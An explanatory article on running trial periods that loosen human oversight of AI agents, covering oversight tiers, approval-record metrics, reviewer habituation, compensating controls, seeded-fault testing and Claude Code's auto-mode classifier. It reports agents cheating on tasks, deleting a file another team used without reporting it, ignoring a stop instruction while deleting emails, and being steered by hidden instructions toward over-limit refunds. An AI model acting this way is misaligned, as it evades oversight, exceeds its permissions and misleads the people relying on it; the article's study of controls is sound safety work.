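# Trial periods for loosening human oversight of AI agents: how they are run, extended and ended

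## Oversight tiers and the purpose of a trial period

A trial period is a limited time in which an organisation lets an AI agent act with less human checking than before and can still reverse the change. Before the trial, people check the agent closely, often by approving its actions one at a time. After the trial, if the results are good enough, the organisation makes the looser arrangement permanent and retires the old checks. The choice of whether to loosen oversight comes up wherever software issues refunds, closes support tickets or edits records. Approving actions takes people's time, and they can't tell from a good record under approval how the agent would perform without it.

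An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal that a person has set. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no agreed exact definition. The framework covers agents that run on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent has a model, written instructions, tools that connect it to other systems, and sometimes a memory. An agent with access to a shop's payment system can pay a refund, not just explain the refund policy as a chatbot can. The model version, instructions, tools and permissions make up the agent's configuration, and a record of good behaviour applies only to the configuration the agent had at the time.

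IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (what it can do) from its autonomy (how far it decides for itself how to act). Tools and permissions fix the action-space, while autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how closely people are involved. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, make nearly the same distinction, calling the action side "agency", and argue that the two are coupled. At higher autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the action-space has to shrink to what the model can handle alone. Loosening oversight raises autonomy, so an organisation that gives the agent new tools on the same day will struggle to tell which change caused any new errors.

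### Four common tiers

An oversight tier is a defined level of human checking for an agent's actions. Four tiers are common, shown here for an agent that pays refunds.

| Tier | When a person comes in | What this means for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every action | A clerk approves each refund |
| Approval of a plan | Before a series of actions | A clerk approves the morning's list, and the agent then pays it |
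| Action within set limits | When an action crosses a limit | The agent pays small refunds and asks about large ones |
| Monitoring with intervention | During or after the action | The agent pays; a clerk reviews some refunds afterwards and can stop the agent |

One agent can work at several tiers at once, because a tier applies to an action class, which is one kind of action with its own record, such as refunds under 100 dollars. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA published, divides its internal IT agent's work this way. It scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles simple tickets, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. These include password resets, access requests and status inquiries, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly.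 For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer signs off on the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

Published scales divide this range into different numbers of levels. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement. Safin and Balta use five, adapted from earlier work by Feng and colleagues and named after the person's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, set out six levels in March 2026. The same level number can mean different things on different scales, and the same arrangement can look strict or loose depending on what counts as an action. For example, an agent might look up orders by itself but wait for a clerk's approval before each payment. If only payments count as actions,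 the agent needs approval for every action. On Safin and Balta's scale, it is at the fourth level of five because it pauses only before consequential steps. A written list of which actions need whose approval is more useful than a level number.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's levels, an increase in autonomy needs justification and authorisation, while a decrease can be automatic. For a trial, this rule matters more than the number of levels. The rule treats them differently because tightening oversight unnecessarily wastes some hours of review, whereas loosening it wrongly lets errors reach customers, possibly for weeks before anyone notices. So a monitoring program may put a refund agent back under approval overnight, but only an authorised person should release it again.

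### Two meanings of "escalation"

People use "escalation" to mean two things. For Safin and Balta, an agent escalates when it decides to pause and hand a case to a person, for instance because the inputs contradict each other or its confidence is low. They contrast this with a checkpoint, a pause that designers set in advance and that happens every time, however good the agent's output. Others use escalation to mean moving an agent to a stricter tier. A log entry marked "escalated" could therefore refer to a single unusual refund or the end of a trial, so it is safer to use the word only for single cases.

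De-escalation means moving an agent from a stricter oversight tier to a looser one. Many teams call this promotion or raised autonomy, because the agent gains freedom as oversight is reduced. Finalisation is the recorded decision that makes the looser tier permanent and retires the earlier controls. Reversion is the return to the stricter tier, during or after the trial.

### The sequence of states

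An action class passes through these states on its way to a looser tier:

1. **Stricter tier.** People approve the agent's actions and log what they accept, change or reject.
2. **Readiness check.** The organisation decides whether the record for this action class and configuration justifies a trial at all.
3. **Control verification.** The organisation tests the compensating controls, the safeguards that will take over the approver's protective work.
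4. **Trial.** The agent acts at the looser tier. The earlier controls stay in force or ready to restore, and reviewers count anomalies: logged events that depart from permitted or expected behaviour, harmful or not.
5. **Decision.** The organisation finalises the change, extends the trial or reverts.

At many points, an agent can stay at its current stage or return to an earlier one. An agent that fails the readiness check stays under approval. If a compensating control fails its test, people keep approving the agent's actions while engineers repair the control. An extension continues the trial with a new end date, and reversion is possible on any day. A configuration change can also interrupt the sequence, because the old record may no longer describe the agent now running. IMDA counts model updates and tool modifications among the events that should trigger a review.

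Much of this would also happen if the organisation switched tiers without a trial and watched the results. A trial adds a fixed end date, when the organisation must decide what to do next, and keeps the old checks available until then. If there is no end date, the looser tier can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Why not switch directly?

The pressure to loosen oversight comes from the burden of review. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that humans cannot approve every action once agents run long chains of them. Their report is the companion on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors. People who see confirmation prompts all day also start to accept them without looking, so the check stops working but still costs money. Bengio and colleagues draw this point partly from submissions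 by Anthropic and Perplexity to a US government consultation. Both companies sell agents and stand to gain from fewer prompts, but IMDA gives a similar warning about alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. In Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more often, so some of their attention apparently moves from approving to watching.

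A good record under approval is not enough reason to remove the approver, because the record reflects the agent and the approver together. If a clerk rejects one refund in 200, the agent may be wrong that often, or it may be wrong five times as often while a tired clerk approves most of the errors. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, because a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Carefully rechecking past approvals can show whether the clerk has been missing errors.

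Even a careful rereading of the log leaves other gaps. When the clerk blocks a wrong refund, nobody learns how long the error would have gone unnoticed, whether the money would have come back, or whether the mistake would have led to others. Customers might behave differently once they hear that no person looks at small refunds, and the agent might behave differently without an approver. Bengio and colleagues list among their research priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, and the presence of an approver is a fairly strong sign of a test. Only a period without prior approval can produce evidence on these points. Some real errors will get through during that period, which is the reason to keep it short and reversible.

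Some action classes don't justify a trial. In IMDA's account, Dayos went from risk scoring to full automation of its simplest tickets with regular audits and no separate trial. That seems defensible for password resets, where every mistake can be corrected. Skipping a trial is harder to defend for payments. Safin and Balta place payments at the highest of their five levels of agency because they are costly to undo, and they consider high agency with high autonomy the hardest combination to deploy in practice. By their reasoning, an organisation that wants to drop approval for payments should first limit what the agent can pay.

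### What official and expert guidance asks for

Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus companion report comes closest to the idea of a trial. Bengio and colleagues want expanded autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default", and ask developers to use data on an agent's demonstrated performance when deciding which approvals to relax. They do not specify how much data is needed, over what period, or who should sign off on the decision. They conclude that governance lags behind the way organisations grant and adjust autonomy.

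IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and it lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action. But in one of its four degrees of human involvement, a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a predefined amount, so an agent could arguably pay small refunds without approval. IMDA also notes that adjusting an agent's autonomy may require a full governance review, and it advises organisations to roll agents out gradually, starting with experienced users, safer tools or lower-risk systems.

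A gradual rollout limits how many people and systems a failure can reach, while a trial period controls what happens when a particular human check is removed. The two can overlap. In October 2025, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began a gradual rollout by giving coding agents to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. During that phase, it built central logging and attacked its own safeguards to test them before moving on to other agencies. GovTech also did some of what a trial period does when it let users choose sandboxes (closed-off environments) in which agents could run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

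The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must design these systems so that the people in charge can detect anomalies, override the output and stop the system safely. *Article 26*, as the European Commission summarises it, requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor operation and keep logs for at least six months. Its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider indicated. A trial plan also needs a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system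 misbehaves, which the privacy professionals' association IAPP asks for as proof of oversight because an organisation chart is not enough.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists Annex III areas that include recruitment, creditworthiness, insurance pricing and law enforcement. Retail refunds are not on that list, so an ordinary shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both articles.

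The Singapore Consensus ties looser approval requirements to performance, IMDA recommends gradual rollout and review, and the AI Act requires only proportionate oversight. None of them prescribes a trial period, so an organisation that wants one has to set its length, error limits and grounds for returning to closer oversight itself.

### An invented example: the refund agent

A retailer has an agent that issues 200 refunds a day, all under 100 dollars, and a clerk approves each one. The retailer wants to let the agent pay without approval and have a clerk review a random 10% afterwards, which is 20 refunds a day. If each approval or review takes three minutes, the clerk's daily work falls from ten hours to one. The planned trial lasts 30 days, so it covers 6,000 refunds.

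The retailer sets two limits. Material errors, which matter but can be corrected, may affect at most 0.5% of refunds. An example is paying 40 dollars to a customer who was owed 25. Critical errors, which cause severe or permanent harm, such as a payment into a stranger's account that the retailer cannot recover, may affect at most 0.05%. An agent exactly at both limits would make about one material error a day and one critical error every ten days, or 30 and 3 over the trial.

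The retailer will detect critical errors more reliably than material ones. Each day its accounts staff reconcile the ledger by comparing the previous day's payments with orders and bank records. The example assumes that this reveals every critical error across all 6,000 refunds, though a day too late to prevent them, while real checks would probably miss some. For material errors the retailer depends on the clerk's sample of 600, which would contain about three such errors if the agent were at the limit.

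## Deciding whether an agent is ready for a trial

Before the trial, the retailer's main evidence about its refund agent is the clerk's log of approvals. The log can't show how the agent acts when nobody checks first, and a high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent's proposals were good.

### Reading the approval record

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines three rates for such a record, plus a separate measure, outcome correctness, of how the actions turned out. The book is about agents that write software, but the measures work for refunds too. Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 proposed refunds, approving 940 unchanged and the other 60 after editing them. In 40 of the 60, the agent had not deducted return postage, and the clerk corrected the amount. In the other 20, the clerk only reworded the message to the customer. A later recheck shows that 3 of the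 940 unchanged refunds were also wrong.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approved proposals ÷ reviewed proposals | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100% |
| Unmodified approval rate | Proposals approved without change ÷ reviewed proposals | 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94% |
| Modification rate | Proposals a person changed ÷ reviewed proposals | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% |
| Outcome correctness | Refunds that proved correct ÷ refunds paid | 997 ÷ 1,000 = 99.7% |

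The approval rate was 100% and almost every customer got the right amount, but the agent was wrong 43 times. Without the clerk, it would have made material errors in 4.3% of refunds, more than eight times the retailer's limit of 0.5%. Jarmak describes the same problem with database queries that a reviewer always approves, but only after correcting the date range or the customer filter. The log therefore has to record what the reviewer changed, because the postage error and the rewording each add one to a count of modifications. Jarmak also wants the categories of change to be defined before anyone calculates the rates.

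A correct outcome must be defined separately for each kind of action. In Jarmak's example, a command to restart a service may finish without an error message while the service stays down. For a refund, checking that the bank accepted the payment is a similarly weak test. A better test is whether the right customer received the right amount only once. Some mistakes surface only when a customer complains weeks later, and the refund stays logged as a success unless someone attaches the complaint to the original proposal.

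A team that leaves out rejected or expired proposals makes the agent look better by removing its failures. A short record is also weak evidence. Nine unmodified approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 both give a rate of 90%, but the rate from ten proposals is much less certain.

Jarmak quotes a practitioner article that proposes a threshold of about 95% unmodified approvals as a starting point, and notes that the article reports no measurement to support it. For the refund agent, 95% would be far too lenient if the changes were to amounts, because the clerk would be correcting ten refunds a day and the retailer's limit allows one.

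### Separate records for separate actions

Jarmak wants each action class to have its own record and promotion decision, because a good record in one class is weak evidence about the risk in another. Hundreds of clean service restarts don't show that the agent can safely replace passwords and access keys, where a mistake can lock people out of the systems they need to fix it.

Pooling the classes can also hide a high modification rate in one of them. Suppose a clerk corrects 2 of the 1,800 delivery updates an agent sends and 20 of the 200 refunds it proposes. The pooled modification rate is 1.1%, but the rate for refunds alone is 10%.

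For some classes of action, no record is good enough to remove human approval. Jarmak permanently requires approval for actions that can't be undone or could cause widespread damage, when a mistake would do more harm than the agent's record can justify risking. In Jarmak's setup, the agent may restart services freely but must get confirmation every time it deletes a code branch or overwrites shared history. Part of the reason is that severe failures may be so rare that the agent would never take enough actions to show that their rate is acceptably low.

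By that standard, a cautious retailer could keep requiring human approval for all refunds, since IMDA counts payments as irreversible. The argument for a trial is that each refund here is under 100 dollars, which limits the loss from any single mistake. One wrong change to a customer's bank details can misdirect every later payment, so the loss has no such limit. These changes should always need human approval, even if the agent has never got one wrong.

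### A new model, prompt or tool

Jarmak writes that changing the model version, the prompts or the surrounding software reopens the question the agent's record was meant to settle, because the record applies to only one configuration. Adding a tool also reopens it, since the tool lets the agent take actions that no reviewer has seen it take.

Test results published in December 2026 show how much the choice of model can matter. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling the check instead of doing the work. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the company runs 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a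 large file another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

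Differences between models from the same developer matter most for a readiness decision, because an organisation can switch between these models in a routine update. Moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have cut the measured rate by about two thirds, and switching from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would have more than doubled it. The estimates are rough, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

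A low cheating rate on a test cannot replace the agent's own record. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% on another test, CheatBench from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures depend on which temptations the testers built in, and neither predicts how often a refund agent will mark a return as received without opening the warehouse record. A high cheating rate is more useful because it gives the retailer a reason to choose another model before spending weeks building a record.

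### A promotion formula, condition by condition

Most published guidance leaves the promotion decision to judgement, but *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit rule. In its framework, an agent has a separate tier for each skill. At first the agent only observes, then it drafts in isolation, then it produces outputs that a person approves, and finally it acts alone under monitoring. The refund agent's planned move corresponds to the last of these steps.

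The rule uses a correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in each non-overlapping window of consecutive outputs. After the initial observation stage, an agent moves up only if it meets every condition that applies.

The correction rate, ρ, must be lower in the current window than it was three windows earlier. Weber and Taneja chose the gap of three to allow for normal variation, but an agent can still meet this condition by chance. If each window covers 1,000 refunds and an agent's true correction rate stays at 0.5%, or about five corrections per window, it will have fewer corrections in the latest window than in the earlier one about 44% of the time. An agent with no corrections in either window would fail because its rate has not fallen.

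The remaining correction rate must also be at or below a threshold that the organisation chooses. This matters more than improvement, since an agent whose correction rate falls from 20% to 10% is getting better but is still far from ready. Weber and Taneja do not specify the threshold or the number of outputs in a window. The retailer could take its threshold from its error limits, counting only corrections of material errors.

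If the organisation has a validated quality scorer, a set share of outputs in the current window must also reach an acceptable score. The scorer can be another AI model that grades outputs against written criteria. It adds evidence that doesn't come from the reviewer, which is useful when the reviewer may be tired. Without a scorer, the formula omits this condition, and all the performance evidence comes from the reviewer's corrections.

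The last condition is human authorisation, which the system must record. The agent cannot promote itself, however good its numbers are. The system demotes a skill automatically, without human approval, when the correction rate rises too far or the inputs look too unfamiliar. To move up again, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and a person has to give a new authorisation.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can indicate rubber-stamping. They recommend that organisations monitor reviewers' engagement and run periodic checks with seeded faults (known errors inserted to see whether the reviewer notices them). But the formula includes neither safeguard. A reviewer whose attention is fading will make fewer corrections each week, which helps the agent meet the first two conditions at once.

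Their small pilot graded the quality of answers and did not test the promotion rule. In each arm, a Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts based on a body of professional material, and a Gemma model graded the answers on six qualities, such as whether the advice was practical and whether it stuck to the sources. The average grade rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 once the system had turned the material into structured guidance. On prompts about a new topic, the grade fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957.

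These results suggest that such a system can detect a drop in graded quality and respond to it. But the pilot did not promote or demote any agent, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The grades were also assigned before any person had checked the answers. It is still unknown whether agents that pass the formula go on to make few errors when they work alone.

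### Why a rising approval rate is weak evidence

Evidence from code review suggests that fading attention is a practical concern. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents to public software projects. Together, these reviewers made 11,429 reviews over seven months. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period.

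Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early period to 36.8% in the late one. Both figures look low because reviewers could also request changes or only leave a comment. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. When the researchers ordered all the reviews by the reviewer's experience at the time, the approval rate was 27.9% in the least experienced tenth and 42.4% in the most experienced tenth.

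Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. At the same time, the median delay between a submission and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because submissions waited longer in a queue, not because reviewers read them more slowly and carefully.

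To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' submissions and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' code. General leniency would have raised both rates. However, the comparison uses monthly totals and does not follow the same individuals across both kinds of code.

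Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the whole pattern best, but they cannot rule out that reviewers approved more because the code was better. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. They give a lot of weight to the drop in comments, though better code would also leave reviewers with less to comment on. Two other findings are harder to explain by updates alone. Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the calendar, and the typical submission did not get smaller.

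*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a controlled test of whether users refuse dangerous commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before running a command. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests during a work session, and only 13.6% refused it. The share was about 17% among testers who saw it early in the session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. An improving agent can't account for this difference, because every planted command was dangerous. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check.

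A rising approval rate therefore cannot justify a trial by itself. If the refund clerk's corrections fall from ten a day to two, the agent may have improved, or the clerk may have stopped comparing each refund with the order. The retailer can find out which by asking someone else to recheck a random sample of approved refunds without knowing what the clerk decided. If that person finds few errors, the drop in corrections suggests that the agent has improved. Later complaints and reversals also help show whether the approvals were sound. Jarmak treats a rising unmodified approval rate together with a rising number of reversals as an argument against promotion.

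### Loosening without a decision

Users often loosen oversight long before anyone plans a trial. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study republished by The Greek Courier, found that Claude Code users increasingly let the agent run without manual approval as they gained experience. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and above 40% among those with 750 or more. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users.

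Anthropic describes the change as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to a preference they already had. The data show what users chose but not whether their trust was justified.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. Some of these rules are much broader than they look, since an agent that can run any Python program can in practice do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

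The vendor can also change the tier. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans began in a mode where an automated classifier checks each action instead of the user. Administrators can set a different default for their organisation, but they have to know that they need to.

Some entries marked "approved" may have had no reviewer. If a clerk selects 50 refunds and presses "approve all", the retailer is not getting the tier of oversight it believes it has. Those 50 entries show only what the agent proposed, so a readiness check cannot count them as human approvals.

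### A readiness checklist for the refund agent

In the invented example, the retailer's engineers rewrite the agent's instructions to fix the postage error. That creates a new configuration, so the record starts again. Over the next 30 days the clerk reviews 6,000 proposals, approves 5,976 unchanged and 18 after changes, and rejects 6. Ten of the changes correct an amount and eight only improve the wording. All six rejected refunds would have been material errors.

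A second clerk then rechecks a random 1,200 of the unchanged approvals and finds one material error, which suggests about five among all 5,976. Adding the ten corrected amounts and the six rejections gives about 21 errors in 6,000, or 0.35%. This is below the 0.5% limit, but if the recheck had found three errors instead of one, the estimate would have been 0.52%. The estimate is therefore too uncertain for finalisation, though it can justify a trial that the retailer can stop on any day.

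The recheck takes 60 hours at three minutes per refund. The looser tier would save nine hours a day, so the retailer would make up that time in about a week.

The retailer starts the trial only if it can confirm every point below. Otherwise the clerk continues to approve each refund.

1. The trial covers one action class, refunds under 100 dollars. Larger refunds and changes to bank details stay under approval.
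2. The log contains every proposal, including any that the clerk rejected or left to expire.
3. A person made each decision separately. The retailer has looked for bulk approvals, standing exceptions and approvals that took only a few seconds.
4. The same model version, instructions, tools and permissions produced the whole record.
5. Someone other than the usual clerk has rechecked a random sample of the approvals, without seeing the clerk's decisions.
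6. The estimated rate of material errors, including those the clerk corrected, is below 0.5%, and neither the proposals nor the payments contained a critical error.
7. Customers have had time to complain about the last refunds in the record, and staff have linked each complaint to its original proposal.
8. The clerk who will review the samples can explain which records the agent consults and how to reverse a wrong payment.
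9. A named manager has read the figures and authorised the trial in writing, for this configuration only.

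## Verifying the controls that replace human review

The refund agent can pass every point on the readiness checklist and still make about 21 material errors a month. The clerk has been stopping most of them, so the retailer needs other safeguards, and evidence that they work, before refunds go out without the clerk's approval.

### What counts as a compensating control

The term "compensating control" comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, defines compensating controls in its glossary as controls that an organisation uses "in lieu of" the standard ones and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection".

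The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) sets more detailed conditions for businesses that handle card payments. A compensating control must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any extra risk from dropping the original. It must also go beyond what the business already has to do. For example, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't count its rule about locking accounts after failed logins as a compensating control, because that rule was already compulsory and doesn't stop anyone from reading a password in transit.

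Likewise, the retailer's daily ledger check adds nothing to make up for the clerk's absence if accounts staff were already reconciling payments while the clerk approved refunds.

The council reserves compensating controls for businesses with a documented technical or business reason for not meeting a requirement. A business that could meet the requirement but prefers another method must use the customised approach instead, and test each control to prove that it works. The card standard doesn't govern AI agents, but the retailer is in a similar position to a business using the customised approach, because it could keep its clerk and has chosen not to.

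Whether the new controls give "equivalent protection" also depends on what they are compared with. In the 30 days before the trial, the clerk corrected or rejected 16 of an estimated 21 errors, or about 76%. The retailer could require its new controls to match that rate, or to stop every wrong refund, as the approvals were meant to do. Anthropic compared its automated check for Claude Code with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low standard if users barely read them. The council's emphasis on intent and rigour favours the stricter comparison. The retailer's own error limits are useful here because they don't depend on how attentive the clerk was.

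### Listing what the clerk prevented

The retailer writes down each kind of mistake that the clerk could stop, and names the control that now prevents, detects or reverses it.

| What the clerk could stop | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A refund above 100 dollars | A cap in the payment system | Prevents it |
| A second refund for the same item | The payment system rejects items already refunded | Prevents it |
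| Payment to a stranger's account | The payment system pays only the card used for the order | Prevents it, unless the agent picks the wrong order |
| A wrong amount | A monitor compares the amount with the order and holds mismatches | Detects it before payment |
| A refund for goods that never came back | The monitor looks for a warehouse scan | Detects it before payment |
| Many wrong refunds in a row | An hourly cap and a stop switch | Limits the loss |
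| A mistake nobody foresaw | The clerk's 10% sample and a procedure for recovering money | Detects some cases and may reverse them |

If the retailer can't fill in the middle column for some kind of refund, the clerk keeps approving that kind.

The caps belong in the payment system because an instruction to the agent is not a reliable limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends enforcing limits at a gateway that every action must pass through, so a cap there applies regardless of what the agent has read or decided.

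Delayed execution gives a person time to act on the monitor's warnings. When the monitor flags a refund, the payment waits up to four hours for the clerk to review it. If nobody looks at it in that time, the refund stays unpaid and goes to a second person. AWS recommends this kind of timeout, which either passes the case on or falls back to a safe default.

### Testing the hard limits

Verification starts with checking whether a limit exists outside the policy document. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do and which controls contain it. A claim about controls fails if a named control is missing from the running system. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has read-only access under the policy, but its credentials allow it to write.

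Once the limit is in place, testers try to get around it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an AI system may operate, uses an invented refund agent much like the retailer's. In the example, testers hide instructions in a note that the agent retrieves, and in 3 of 20 attempts the agent tries to pay more than it is allowed to. The testers then force 25 over-limit payment attempts, and the server rejects them all.

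Zero failures in 25 trials is weaker evidence than it looks. With no failures in n independent trials, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 25 trials this is 13.7%, above the 10% limit the invented company had set in advance, so Srivastava treats the claim as unresolved. The company then adds a separate authorisation service, and an independent reviewer forces 60 payments. None goes through, so the upper bound falls to 6.0% and the control passes for a small pilot. Hidden notes can still lead the agent to attempt the payments, but the server now contains these mistakes.

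The formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. A fixed software rule will treat the same 101-dollar refund the same way 60 times, so repeating it proves little. The retailer learns more from varied attempts, such as two 75-dollar refunds on a 150-dollar order, or a payment the agent resends after a timeout. The split refund would pass a cap on single payments, so the cap also has to apply to the total refunded on each order.

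Srivastava grades controls on four levels. At the first, the control exists. At the second, someone has reviewed its design. At the third, tests have shown that it meets thresholds fixed beforehand, and at the fourth, an independent party has verified those tests. A control that misses its threshold stays at the second level. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* has a similar rule for card payments, under which an assessor who helped to design a control cannot also assess it. R-BED is untested, and Srivastava reports no evidence that it improves decisions.

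### Seeded faults and the catch rate

A monitor needs a different kind of test, because it will miss some errors even when it works as designed. The retailer can use seeded faults to estimate the monitor's catch rate, which is the share of real errors it detects. While the clerk still approves every refund, a tester who did not build the monitor adds 50 wrong refunds to the queue. The payment system recognises them as tests and never pays them.

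The monitor flags 35 of the 50, a catch rate of 70%. Another 50 faults would probably give a somewhat different figure, so the retailer also calculates a 95% interval. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.70, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 56% to 81%. The exact method that Srivastava uses gives a slightly wider range, about 55% to 82%. If the agent makes 21 errors in 30 days, the monitor would miss about six of them, but four to nine misses would be consistent with the Wilson interval. With 200 faults and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

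A monitor's average detection rate can also hide a dangerous gap. Suppose the 50 faults consisted of 30 wrong amounts, 10 missing returns and 10 refunds on the wrong customer's order. The monitor caught 27 of the wrong amounts, 8 of the missing returns and none of the wrong-customer refunds. Its overall rate is still 70%, but it missed every fault that could send money to a stranger. Improving the monitor might take weeks, so the retailer instead adds a rule to the payment system requiring that the order belong to the customer who asked for the refund, and this rule needs its own test.

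The faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, which the retailer can find in the clerk's old corrections. It should set some of these aside before building the monitor, because the engineers might otherwise tune the monitor to the cases used to test it. The retailer also runs the monitor on correct refunds to measure its false-alarm rate, since every false alarm takes some of the clerk's time.

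A monitor stops an error only if someone acts on its alert in time and the action contains the harm. Srivastava therefore multiplies the probabilities of detection, timely action and containment. For example, if a monitor flags 70% of payment errors, a clerk reaches 90% of those before the payment leaves, and 95% of the clerk's interventions succeed, the system stops about 60% of errors.

### Replacing approval prompts in Claude Code

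Anthropic has published detailed figures for an automated check that replaces approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower stage then reconsiders what the filter flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

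| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The observed miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a code submission does not give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

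By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

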